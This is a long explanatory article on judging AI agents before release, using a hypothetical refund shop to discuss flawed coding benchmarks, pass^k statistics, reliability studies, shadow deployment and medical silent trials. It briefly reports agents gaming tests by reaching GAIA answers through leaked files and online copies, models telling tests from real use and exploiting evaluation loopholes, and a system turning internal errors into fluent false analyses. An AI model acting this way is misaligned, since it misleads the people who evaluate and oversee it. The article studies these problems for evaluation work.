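All 27 companies were connected to one startup accelerator, and almost half of those invited didn't answer, so the percentages may not hold for larger firms. The refund shop, with its 500 tasks, would be unusually well prepared among these companies.

### Tests that reject correct work

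Benchmark scores can also be too low, although each comparison so far suggests that they are too high. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had earlier recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had found design flaws and signs that models had seen the tasks in training. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

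An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task inside the project's code and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

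| Fault | Example | Likely effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a function name that the request never gives. | Too low |
| Underspecified request | The tests check a requirement that the agent couldn't have inferred. | Too low |
| Misleading request | The description asks for one behaviour and the tests expect another. | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests skip part of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch passes. | Too high |

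The audit doesn't show how much scores would change without the faulty tasks, but the possible range can be calculated. If 200 tasks are broken and 531 are sound, a model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, including at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed those because the tests were weak or because it correctly guessed what they checked for. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 73%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%. OpenAI reviewed only the tasks that its filter had flagged, and any faults among the other 445 would widen this range.

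These faults affect the other coding studies too. Kim and colleagues took some of their tasks from SWE-bench Pro and made more of the requests underspecified by removing the desired behaviour from them. In its main analysis, METR assumes that the grader was right whenever it rejected a SWE-bench Verified patch. METR checked 31 rejected patches for 27 tasks and found a wrongful rejection in only one task, but it hadn't chosen the patches at random.

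### The 37% gap

Articles about agents often repeat that performance falls by 37% between the laboratory and production, a figure that Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites from an Amazon Web Services report. Mehta studied six agents on 300 business tasks and asked 15 experts how ready they thought the agents were, but he didn't measure the agents in production. *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, by the outsourcing company Firstsource, attributes the 37% to Mehta's study.

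The 37-point difference in the cited report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), is between two designs in the same simulation. A team of specialised agents completed 90% of 30 software tasks, and a single agent with all the team's tools completed 53%. In both cases, language models played the users and supplied the tools' responses. The report therefore doesn't support the claim about production. Solozobov (2026) warns in *DEMM-Bench* that popular figures about agent deployment are often repeated from summaries whose denominators don't match the original claim.

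### Why there is no single discount

The refund shop has no standard amount to subtract from its benchmark score of 94.1%. Subtracting the gap between the grader and the maintainers would give an expected success rate of 69.9% and about 6,000 failed cases a day. Subtracting the drop seen with realistic requests would give 87.7% and about 2,500. Averaging the two would be meaningless, because the published figures count different things and vary widely within each study.

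| Study | What the figure counts | Main figure | Spread within the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Points between the automated score and the corrected merge rate | 24.2 | 18.3 to 43.1, depending on the project |
| Kim and colleagues | Points lost when the request becomes realistic | 6.4 | 4.0 to 8.0, depending on the model |
| Lu and colleagues | Score out of 100 on company tasks | 64.4 for the best combination | 30.0 to 62.0, average by field |
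| OpenAI | Share of tasks with serious faults | About 30% | 27.4% to 34.1%, depending on the reviewers |

The gaps can't be added or multiplied to get a combined gap. After correction, the maintainers' merge rate was about 57% of the automated score, and models given realistic requests kept about 86% of their original score. Multiplying the two gives 49%, but this is right only if maintainers reject the same share of passing patches whether the request is detailed or vague. They might reject a larger share after vague requests, because the agent has guessed more. They might instead reject a smaller share, if the patches lost to vague requests are mostly ones they would have rejected anyway. Neither study tested this.

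The gap between scores and real use measured for one benchmark may not hold for another, even if both carry the same label. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared the reference solutions to 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks on three measures: how widely each change was spread across the project, how much code it added compared with what it removed, and how central and complex the surrounding code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two measures. SWE-bench Verified and another benchmark that also consists mainly of bug fixes differed on all three.

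Refund work differs more from either benchmark than the two benchmarks differ from each other. To find its own gaps, the shop would need to have clerks grade a sample of the runs that passed. It would also need to rewrite some of its 500 tasks in its customers' words.

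## What passing a benchmark establishes and what it leaves open

No standard discount turns a benchmark score into a production forecast, so the shop has to ask what it can conclude from the score alone. The common claim that passing a benchmark isn't sufficient for release holds up well, but the accompanying claim that an agent that fails isn't ready needs several qualifications.

### Why failures carry more weight than passes

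Suppose the kettle case is one of the shop's test tasks, and the candidate refunds the toaster instead in eight of ten runs. The answer key is correct, customers send such messages every day, and the order lookup works as it does in production. The shop has good reason to expect the same mistake with real customers. A pass would show only that the agent can handle this message from this simulated customer, with this prompt and a payment system that always responds immediately.

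Failing a benchmark can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose half of all candidates are ready for release, and 95% of those pass the benchmark. Suppose 60% of the unready candidates also pass, because the suite doesn't contain the cases they get wrong. Passing then raises the probability that a candidate is ready from 50% to 61%, or 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), while failing lowers it to 11%, or 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40).

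Agents can also pass a task without the ability it is meant to test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website of a study described below, reports three leaks in the researchers' own tests on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and work with files. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and agents often went straight to online copies of the answers. The researchers have since closed these leaks. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They are concerned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected, but the same behaviour would also make a pass weaker evidence for the shop.

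### Whether a pass is necessary

The argument from failure depends on a sound test, and the audits of coding benchmarks found many unsound ones. Customer-service benchmarks have the same problem. The Princeton researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because another group had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's page about the selection, *Benchmark*, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Other tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

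Overly strict tests mainly make failures less informative. Suppose half of the candidates are ready, and a stricter test lowers the pass rate from 95% to 70% for ready candidates and from 60% to 45% for the others. A candidate that passes has about a 61% chance of being ready under either test, but the chance that a failing candidate is ready rises from 11% to 35%.

A failure may also be irrelevant to the work the agent would do. If the shop sends every gift-card order to its staff, a candidate that mishandles gift cards could still be fit for everything else.

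Many companies release agents without any benchmark. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had such systems. They collected the data between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, defined as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of live operation. One of the other five had built a benchmark from scratch with expert answers, and four had assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

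The teams had practical reasons. Regulated fields often have no public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One company that makes voice agents gives each client different tools and dialogue, so no single set of tasks would fit all of them. For an insurance agent, mistakes became apparent only later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

These interviews show that companies can release an agent without a benchmark, but they don't show that the agents were ready, because the researchers studied systems that had reached users and had no comparison group of failed ones. The researchers also caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Many teams relied on people in place of tests. Of the survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checks, and 68% of the agents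 took at most ten steps before a person intervened. At one interviewed company, an agent recommends repairs to online services and engineers carry them out, whereas the refund agent pays customers without anyone's approval.

A company should not let an agent handle a kind of case if the agent repeatedly fails a correct test task of that kind, the task also occurs in production, and no later check would catch the error. A low average score doesn't rule out every use of an agent. No particular benchmark is necessary either, but a company without a benchmark still needs evidence about such cases, for example from staff who check the agent's proposals.

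### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

To find repeated failures, the engineers have to run each task several times. Besides pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, they can then report pass@k, the chance that at least one does. For a task on which each independent run succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks.

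Of the two refund agents that both averaged 90%, the one that always fails the same tasks has the higher pass^8, at 90% against 43%. The erratic agent has the higher pass@8, at almost exactly 100% against 90%, because all eight of its attempts at a task would have to fail.

pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, like a programmer who has eight patches and keeps one that passes the tests. A customer gets one conversation, and the shop can't easily take back a refund to the wrong person. For the shop, pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result. It doesn't replace the average, which still determines the expected number of failures. On a live mix like the test suite, both agents would fail 2,000 cases a day.

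The engineers don't know p, so they must estimate pass^k from the runs they have. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, they can use the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. This share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

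### The agent reliability study

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k covers only identical repetitions, while in production users rephrase their requests, interfaces fail and data formats change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents both on identical repetitions and under changed conditions. The Princeton group ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA questions and the 26 airline tasks. They defined twelve metrics in four groups.

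| Dimension | How they measured it | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | They ran each task five times and compared the results, the actions and the cost. | Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They chose similar actions across runs but in varying order. |
| Robustness | They reworded requests, made tools fail and changed data formats, then divided the success rate by the normal one. | Most models coped well with failing tools and new formats. Rewording still hurt some of them. |
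| Predictability | They asked each agent, after a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. | Stated confidence moved closer to actual success rates. On GAIA, models got no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. |
| Safety | GPT-4o read each trajectory, looked for broken rules and rated their severity. | Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tasks. |

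The group measured outcome consistency by calculating (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the lower figures in the first preprint are out of date.

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. The next table illustrates this with three models on the airline tasks, using figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the corresponding pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

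| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to failing tools | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Claude 3 Haiku is nearly as consistent as GPT-5.2 because it fails most tasks every time.

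The study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The published figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 fit three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. If there were three, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. A difference of one task could easily be chance, so there is no clear sign that the newer model is more consistent. But GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19 tasks on all three runs, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2. Pass^3, the share of tasks passed on all three runs, was therefore at least 69% for GPT-5.5 and at most 50% for GPT-5.2.

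Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so a model that goes from consistently failing a task to consistently passing it scores no higher on outcome consistency, even though the shop would care a great deal about that improvement. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

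Their overall score also has limited room to grow because it averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and Princeton lists robustness scores between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 models. For that reason alone, the overall score would probably rise more slowly than accuracy.

The perfect scores with failing tools deserve some suspicion. The test software interrupts 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries each one up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of interrupted calls, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of its calls. An interrupted call also never takes effect, so the test doesn't cover the danger in the kettle case, where a payment goes through but the confirmation arrives late.

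The combined safety score also obscures how often the agent breaks rules. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 even though it broke at least one rule in 6.4% of runs, because the formula multiplies the violation rate by the severity of the violations and subtracts the product from 1. At the shop, the same rate would mean 1,280 cases a day. GPT-4o judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues list its reliability among the study's limitations, along with the use of one harness per benchmark.

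They also warn companies against treating good reliability scores as sufficient for release. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal the user doesn't share.

### How much a clean test can rule out

Wrong payments are a common violation, so suppose the shop checks for them specifically. The candidate fails about 30 of the 500 test tasks but never pays the wrong amount. The shop wants to know how often the candidate might still pay the wrong amount in production.

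Let p be the chance of a wrong payment in any one run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a wrong payment is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make such a clean result very unlikely, so the engineers look for the value of p at which its probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 clean runs, the bound is 0.6%, so at 20,000 cases a day the shop can't rule out about 120 wrong payments daily.

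The true number could also be zero. The bound means that if the rate were above 0.6%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the rate is below 0.6%. That conclusion would require an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test.

The shop needs about 30,000 runs without a wrong payment to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or two wrong payments a day. If one run contains a wrong payment, the shop needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no other errors.

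The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every wrong payment. If it misses half of them, 500 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.2%, or 240 wrong payments a day. The test cases must resemble live ones too, which is already doubtful given the change in the mix of requests. More generally, Rabanser and colleagues note that reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a set period under set conditions. For agents, the field has not yet agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests to expect or which conditions to assume. A shop that handles refunds can settle these points more easily than a company whose agent browses the whole web.

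### Repeated runs of the same tasks

The engineers might try to reach 30,000 runs by running their 500 tasks 60 times each. But runs of the same task tend to have the same result, so each repetition adds less information than a new task would. The loss depends on the correlation ρ between the results of two runs of the same task. If the engineers run each task *m* times, for *n* runs in total, the effective sample size is

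n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The divisor is the factor by which correlation between runs of the same task increases the variance of the average result. The effective sample size falls from the number of runs when the correlation is 0 to the number of tasks when it is 1.

Suppose the shop has only 50 tasks and runs each of them ten times, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is 500/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 91 independent runs. If all 500 runs are clean, the bound on wrong payments is about 3.2%, or 650 a day, rather than the 0.6% that 500 independent runs would give. More repetitions would help very little, because at this correlation the effective sample size for 50 tasks can't exceed 100. The plan to run 500 tasks 60 times gives an effective sample size of about 980, far fewer than the 30,000 total runs.

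These figures are approximate, since the formula describes the variance of an average and not the chance of a clean test. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, though, as the Princeton results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 imply correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for success in general. The engineers couldn't estimate the correlation for wrong payments from a clean test, because it contains no failures to compare. They should spend their budget on new tasks to learn how rare an error is, and on repetitions to check whether results on a given task are stable.

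New tasks can also be correlated. If the engineers write 100 tasks from one template and change only the product and the price, the agent will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation authorities aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence by testing a single system would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

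In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for a long time without failing. They found that the observer should give the system only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

The same reasoning applies to the shop. If the engineers start by treating every rate of wrong payments between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after *n* clean runs the chance that the next *m* are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 500 clean runs, there is an even chance of a wrong payment in the next 500 cases, or 36 minutes of live operation. The chance of a full day without one is 2.4%.

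Ricky Butler and George Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that combining programs doesn't remove the need to measure very rare failures. A company could combine two programs so that the system fails only if both do. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But to confirm that the failures are independent, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which is again too rare to measure. Experiments had already shown that programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent.

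The shop would face this problem if it had a second agent check every refund. In their paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Multiplying the error rates of the agent and its checker would then make the pair look much safer than it is.

The usual reply is that engineers start with some basis for judging a system. They know how similar systems have performed, how carefully the team worked and which failures the design makes impossible. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence adds confidence but doubted that it could justify the extreme levels demanded of aircraft.

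The shop needs a far lower level, so a design argument can help it more. Its engineers could make the payment system reject a second refund for the same item, whatever the agent requests. The claim that double refunds can't happen would then depend on a short piece of ordinary code, which engineers can read and test thoroughly. Several of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed restrict agents similarly, with read-only access, rule-based checks before a change takes effect, or intermediate software that hides the details of the production system.

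Suppose a code review leaves the engineers 90% confident that the block works, and that a faulty block would allow a double refund once in 1,000 cases. A faulty block would still have a 61% chance (0.999^500) of producing 500 clean runs, so a clean test of that size lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 6.3%. After 3,000 independent clean runs, the probability is about 0.5%. If the engineers had started out only 50% confident, 500 clean runs would have left a 38% chance of a fault. With a test of this size, most of the confidence comes from the review, so the conclusion is almost worthless if the review was careless.

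Simple rules can't block every error. The mistaken €45 refund for the toaster, for example, goes to the right customer, for an item she bought, within the refund period. To measure how often the agent makes this kind of mistake, the shop needs many varied cases, and its customers supply 30,000 every day and a half.

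## Running an agent on live cases without letting it act

Shadow mode lets the shop test its agent on the variety of live cases that its 500 tasks lack. A mistaken refund costs nothing because the harness records it without issuing it. The incumbent handles every case as usual, so the engineers can compare the two agents on the same customers. This comparison is limited because the incumbent also makes mistakes and customers reply only to the incumbent.

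### The procedure

For the kettle case, a shadow run has seven steps.

1. The harness copies the live case. The customer's message goes to the incumbent, and a copy goes to the candidate. The incumbent must never have to wait for the candidate.
2. The harness isolates the candidate's state. The candidate gets its own memory and a snapshot of the shop's records from the moment the message arrived. Without the snapshot, it might look up the order a minute after the incumbent has refunded it, see that the customer already has her €38, and rightly refuse to pay again. The log would then contain a disagreement caused only by timing.
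3. The harness stops every write. The order lookup only reads, so it can run on the snapshot. When the candidate tries to issue a refund or message the customer, the harness intercepts the call. It can end the run there or return a simulated confirmation so that the candidate carries on.
4. The harness records the proposed trajectory, including the arguments of each call, the draft messages, the time each step took, and the versions of the model, prompts and tools.
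5. A program compares the proposed actions with the incumbent's. The order, the amount and the recipient should match, while the wording of messages can differ.
6. An experienced clerk judges a sample of the disagreements without knowing which agent proposed what. The clerk can also decide that both were right or that neither was.
7. The shop applies a promotion rule that it wrote before the run. For example, the candidate may move on to a canary release if clerks find it at least as accurate as the incumbent and if it proposed no refund to the wrong person.

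The shop needs to write the rule before it sees the results because the people who read them usually built the candidate and want to release it. If they choose the thresholds afterwards, they can probably find some that the candidate meets. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, lists evidence that such a rule could use: agreement with human decisions, how often people override the agent, how often it declines to answer, incidents, policy violations, speed, cost, coverage of tasks, and stability across teams and shifts. It leaves the thresholds to each operator because they depend on the field. Under CHAP, an agent that leaves shadow mode enters a trial mode, in which its output can reach people but someone reviews every result.

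In step 3, the refund call never reaches the payment system, so a candidate could run in shadow mode for a month without anyone finding out that its refund tool pays twice after a timeout.

### Four arrangements that people call shadow mode

The procedure above uses mirrored traffic. People also use the term, or something close to it, for three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What runs | What happens to the output |
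| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirrored traffic | A candidate on copies of live requests | Engineers read it later. |
| Hidden advice | A model on cases that people decide | Researchers store it where the staff on the case can't see it. |
| Read-only access | An agent that can query live systems but has no tool that changes them | Staff see it and may act on it. |
| Log-only rule | A rule that would block or flag something | The system records what it would have blocked. |

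Read-only access differs most from the others because the agent's advice can change what people do. If an agent wrongly attributes an outage to the payment system, engineers may spend an hour on the wrong repair.

PayPal uses two of these techniques in its gateway, the software that passes the company's requests to outside language models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway copies traffic to a separate measuring service. The original request never waits for the copy and isn't affected if the measuring service fails. New spending limits start as log-only rules. The gateway calculates and reports how much of a budget each user has spent, but blocks no one. PayPal does this so that a faulty limit can't cut off AI tools for the whole company.

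A log-only rule identifies the requests that a limit would have stopped, but it can't show what users would do next. At PayPal, a blocked user might wait until next month, ask for a larger budget, or switch to another family of models, since a limit on one family leaves the others available.

PayPal also replaced the program that evaluates these rules, running the old and new versions side by side while a suite of tests checked that they made identical decisions. The decisions had to match because the new program had to apply the same policy. But a refund candidate that always agreed with the incumbent would be no more accurate, so agreement alone is a poor reason to promote it.

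### Agreement and accuracy

If the incumbent is right in 90% of cases, the candidate agrees with it in 88%, and every case has exactly one right answer, the candidate's accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 98%.

- At the low end, the incumbent is right in all of the 12% of cases where the two disagree, so the candidate is wrong in all of them. The candidate also shares the incumbent's mistakes, which are another 10% of cases. That leaves 78%.
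- At the high end, the candidate is right in all of the 10% of cases that the incumbent gets wrong. In the other 2% of cases where they disagree, the incumbent is right and the candidate is wrong. That leaves 98%.

If some cases have two acceptable answers, such as a refund or a replacement, the upper limit rises to 100%, because both agents can be right when they disagree.

Reviewing disagreements is the quickest way to find out which agent is better. Wherever the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these cases cancel out of the difference:

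candidate's accuracy − incumbent's accuracy = d × (c − i)

Here d is the share of cases in which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. Of those disagreements, c is the share in which the candidate is right, and i is the share in which the incumbent is right.

Of 20,000 cases a day, the two agents disagree on about 2,400. Suppose clerks review a random 400 of these and find the candidate right in 200, the incumbent right in 140, and neither right in 60. The candidate's success rate is then higher by 0.12 × (0.50 − 0.35), or 1.8 percentage points, which means 360 fewer failed cases a day. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.1 points, so the candidate is probably better.

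To estimate the candidate's accuracy, the clerks also need to review some cases where the candidate and the incumbent agree. The incumbent's 90% figure needs a source too. If 390 of 400 sampled agreements are right, the candidate's accuracy is 0.88 × 0.975 + 0.12 × 0.50, or 91.8%, with a margin of about 1.5 points. Reviewing 800 cases has narrowed the range from 20 points to about 3.

The sample of agreements also reveals mistakes that both agents make. In this example, they amount to 2.2% of all cases, or 440 a day, and a program that flags only differences would miss them all. Shared mistakes are especially likely when both agents use the same model or when the candidate learned from the incumbent's decisions.

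*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a candidate of the second kind, a small model trained on the recorded decisions of a production agent that runs on GPT-5.4-nano. Such training aims for high agreement, so the developers also required a blinded human evaluation. They compared the agreement rate with how often the original model agreed with itself when it repeated a decision, measured on 150 random cases. The refund shop should make the same comparison. If the incumbent repeats its own decision in only 91% of cases, an exact copy would disagree with it 9% of the time, and most of the candidate's 12% disagreement could be chance.

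### After the first different action

Suppose the incumbent offers the customer €38, and the candidate would have asked for a photo of the cracked lid. The customer sees only the incumbent's offer and accepts the money. Asked for a photo, she might have sent one, given up in annoyance, or admitted that the lid was fine. The shop will never know which, so it can't observe what the candidate would have done next.

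A shadow run takes its starting cases from the true p(s₀) in the formula for the probability of a trajectory, which no benchmark can do. But once the candidate chooses a different action from the incumbent, the log contains only responses to the incumbent's action. Carmakers met the same limit when they ran driver-assistance software in the background while a person drove. If the software would have braked a second earlier, the recording still contains only other drivers' reactions to the person at the wheel.

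*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) calls success rates "on-policy quantities", meaning that they depend on the histories an agent encounters when it is the one acting. A shadow run doesn't show what the candidate would have encountered after departing from the incumbent's actions, and this gap grows with the length of the task. If the candidate has a 95% chance of picking the same action as the incumbent at each decision, independently of the other decisions, the two agree throughout 81% of cases with four decisions but only 36% of cases with 20. Only these cases are fully observed, and the candidate did nothing new in them, so any advantage it has over the incumbent must lie in the other cases.

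The engineers could keep the run going by giving the candidate the incumbent's real history before each decision and asking what it would do next. They would get a proposal for every step, but the candidate's mistakes would not affect later steps. If it mistook the toaster for the kettle at step 2, the incumbent's correct history would put it right at step 3, and the log would show one error even though the whole case would have failed with a real customer. This method can also hide benefits, because a candidate that asks for the order number at the start gets no credit for the shorter conversation that would have followed.

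In a test environment, researchers can return to the same point and try each option, which a shop can't do with a live customer. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses this kind of replay because interaction logs contain only the action that an agent took. At each checkpoint, the researchers forced every permitted intervention in turn, let a fixed agent continue from there, and scored the result. The best action still changed at 345 of 725 checkpoints over three repetitions of the procedure.

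*The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, a tianpan.co blog post about chat systems, concludes that a clean shadow run should be required for release but should never be the reason for it. The post opens with a candidate that matched the incumbent in shadow mode and failed within a day of reaching users. It names no company and gives no data, but its argument doesn't depend on this story. Shadow mode can catch a candidate that crashes on unusual messages, writes malformed tool calls or exceeds a provider's rate limit, because these failures appear before any customer has to respond. A team can learn whether the candidate solves customers' problems only by letting some customers talk to it.

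This objection is strongest for long conversations. If the candidate's first decision settles the case, such as whether to send a message to the agent or to staff, a clerk can judge almost everything that matters from the log.

### Side effects, privacy, cost and delay

The candidate can still cause side effects when its writes are blocked. If it makes three lookups per case on the live database, it adds 60,000 queries a day, which can slow the incumbent down. An outside fraud-checking service might count the candidate's query as a second refund attempt by the same customer. The engineers therefore have to sort tools by what they actually change, not by whether the documentation lists them as read-only.

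Shadow mode also sends customers' data to a system that isn't serving them, often one from a new provider. PayPal's gateway can replace personal details with invented ones in the same format before a request leaves the company, then restore the originals in the reply. Sasidharan and colleagues caution that detecting such details is probabilistic, so this reduces exposure without eliminating it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a study in the British health service that anonymised all data and hid the output from clinicians. Because patients' care didn't change, local governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation. Researchers in the United States usually qualify for a faster ethics review at this stage, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but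 the review board must still decide whether the system is a medical device.

The shop pays to run a second agent on every case without using its work, and it also pays the clerks to review cases. At three minutes per case, 800 reviews take 40 hours, and reviewing all 2,400 disagreements from a single day would take 120 hours. The shop can cut the cost of running the agent by shadowing a random tenth of its cases. It would still collect the 400 disagreements it needs in two days, but rare errors would take ten times as long to appear.

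Some outcomes are known only long after the run. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long a child with heart disease will stay. Researchers stored a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, hid it from clinicians, and compared it with the actual stay. They only had to wait for each stay to end, because a hidden prediction couldn't change its length.

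The shop can also wait for some outcomes, such as a bank's decision on a disputed payment, but only for what the incumbent did. If the incumbent paid a refund that the candidate would have refused, the shop can later inspect the returned kettle and find out which decision was right. When only the candidate would have paid, there is no refund to dispute, so the shop has to rely on the clerk's judgement in place of the missing outcome.

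### Silent trials in medicine

Medical researchers have developed this method furthest, and they call it a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model tested there uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which are obstructed and will need surgery. From August to December 2020, the clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions.

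The researchers measured the model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 |
| Same kidneys, with the patient's age and the side of the kidney added to the model | 0.51 |
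| Same kidneys, after a correction to the image files | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, after retraining | 0.91 |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. These are ordinary changes in the mix of cases, and adjusting for them barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the model's performance recovered when the researchers converted the new images to JPEGs.

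That was a gap in support, because the original data contained no images in the new format. Reweighting the original test results by age or side could not have predicted the failure. The refund agent could fail the same way if the live order system wrote dates differently from the test database, and one day in shadow mode would probably reveal the problem.

The 0.85 comes from the same cases the researchers used to find the fault, so the second silent trial is the fairer test. In that trial the model identified 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve the blockage. Surgeons decided whether to operate, so the trial partly measures agreement with surgeons, and the earlier warning about agreement applies here.

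Silent trials suit this kind of model better than they suit agents, because the model makes one prediction per scan and a hidden prediction can't change the course of the infant's illness. Hiding predictions also prevents staff responses from distorting the model's measured performance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which successful models appeared to get worse after release, because staff acted on the warnings and prevented the predicted outcomes. However, a silent trial can't show whether clinicians would decide better with the model's help. To test that, *TRIAGE* calls for studies in which clinicians see the output and researchers measure what changes.

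Even in medicine the evidence is limited. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies that met their criteria among 1,214 records. They describe the silent stage as "methodologically variable and not yet standardised". In one of the studies, a model performed stably while clinicians couldn't see its output, so performance doesn't always collapse in a silent trial as it did in Toronto. El Arab and colleagues treat the language-model studies in their review as evidence from before deployment, and none of those studies monitored a system in routine care.

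### A monitor that ran in shadow for 26 days

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) describes in detail a shadow run inside a production agent system in which language models write daily digests and analyses. Wu, an independent researcher, built the software that ran in shadow mode, a monitor that reads the agent's output and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. In an earlier study of the same system, Wu had found that about 70% of silent failures came to light only when a person read the output. In the most dangerous silent failures, the system turned an internal error into fluent, false text. For example, it once turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis".

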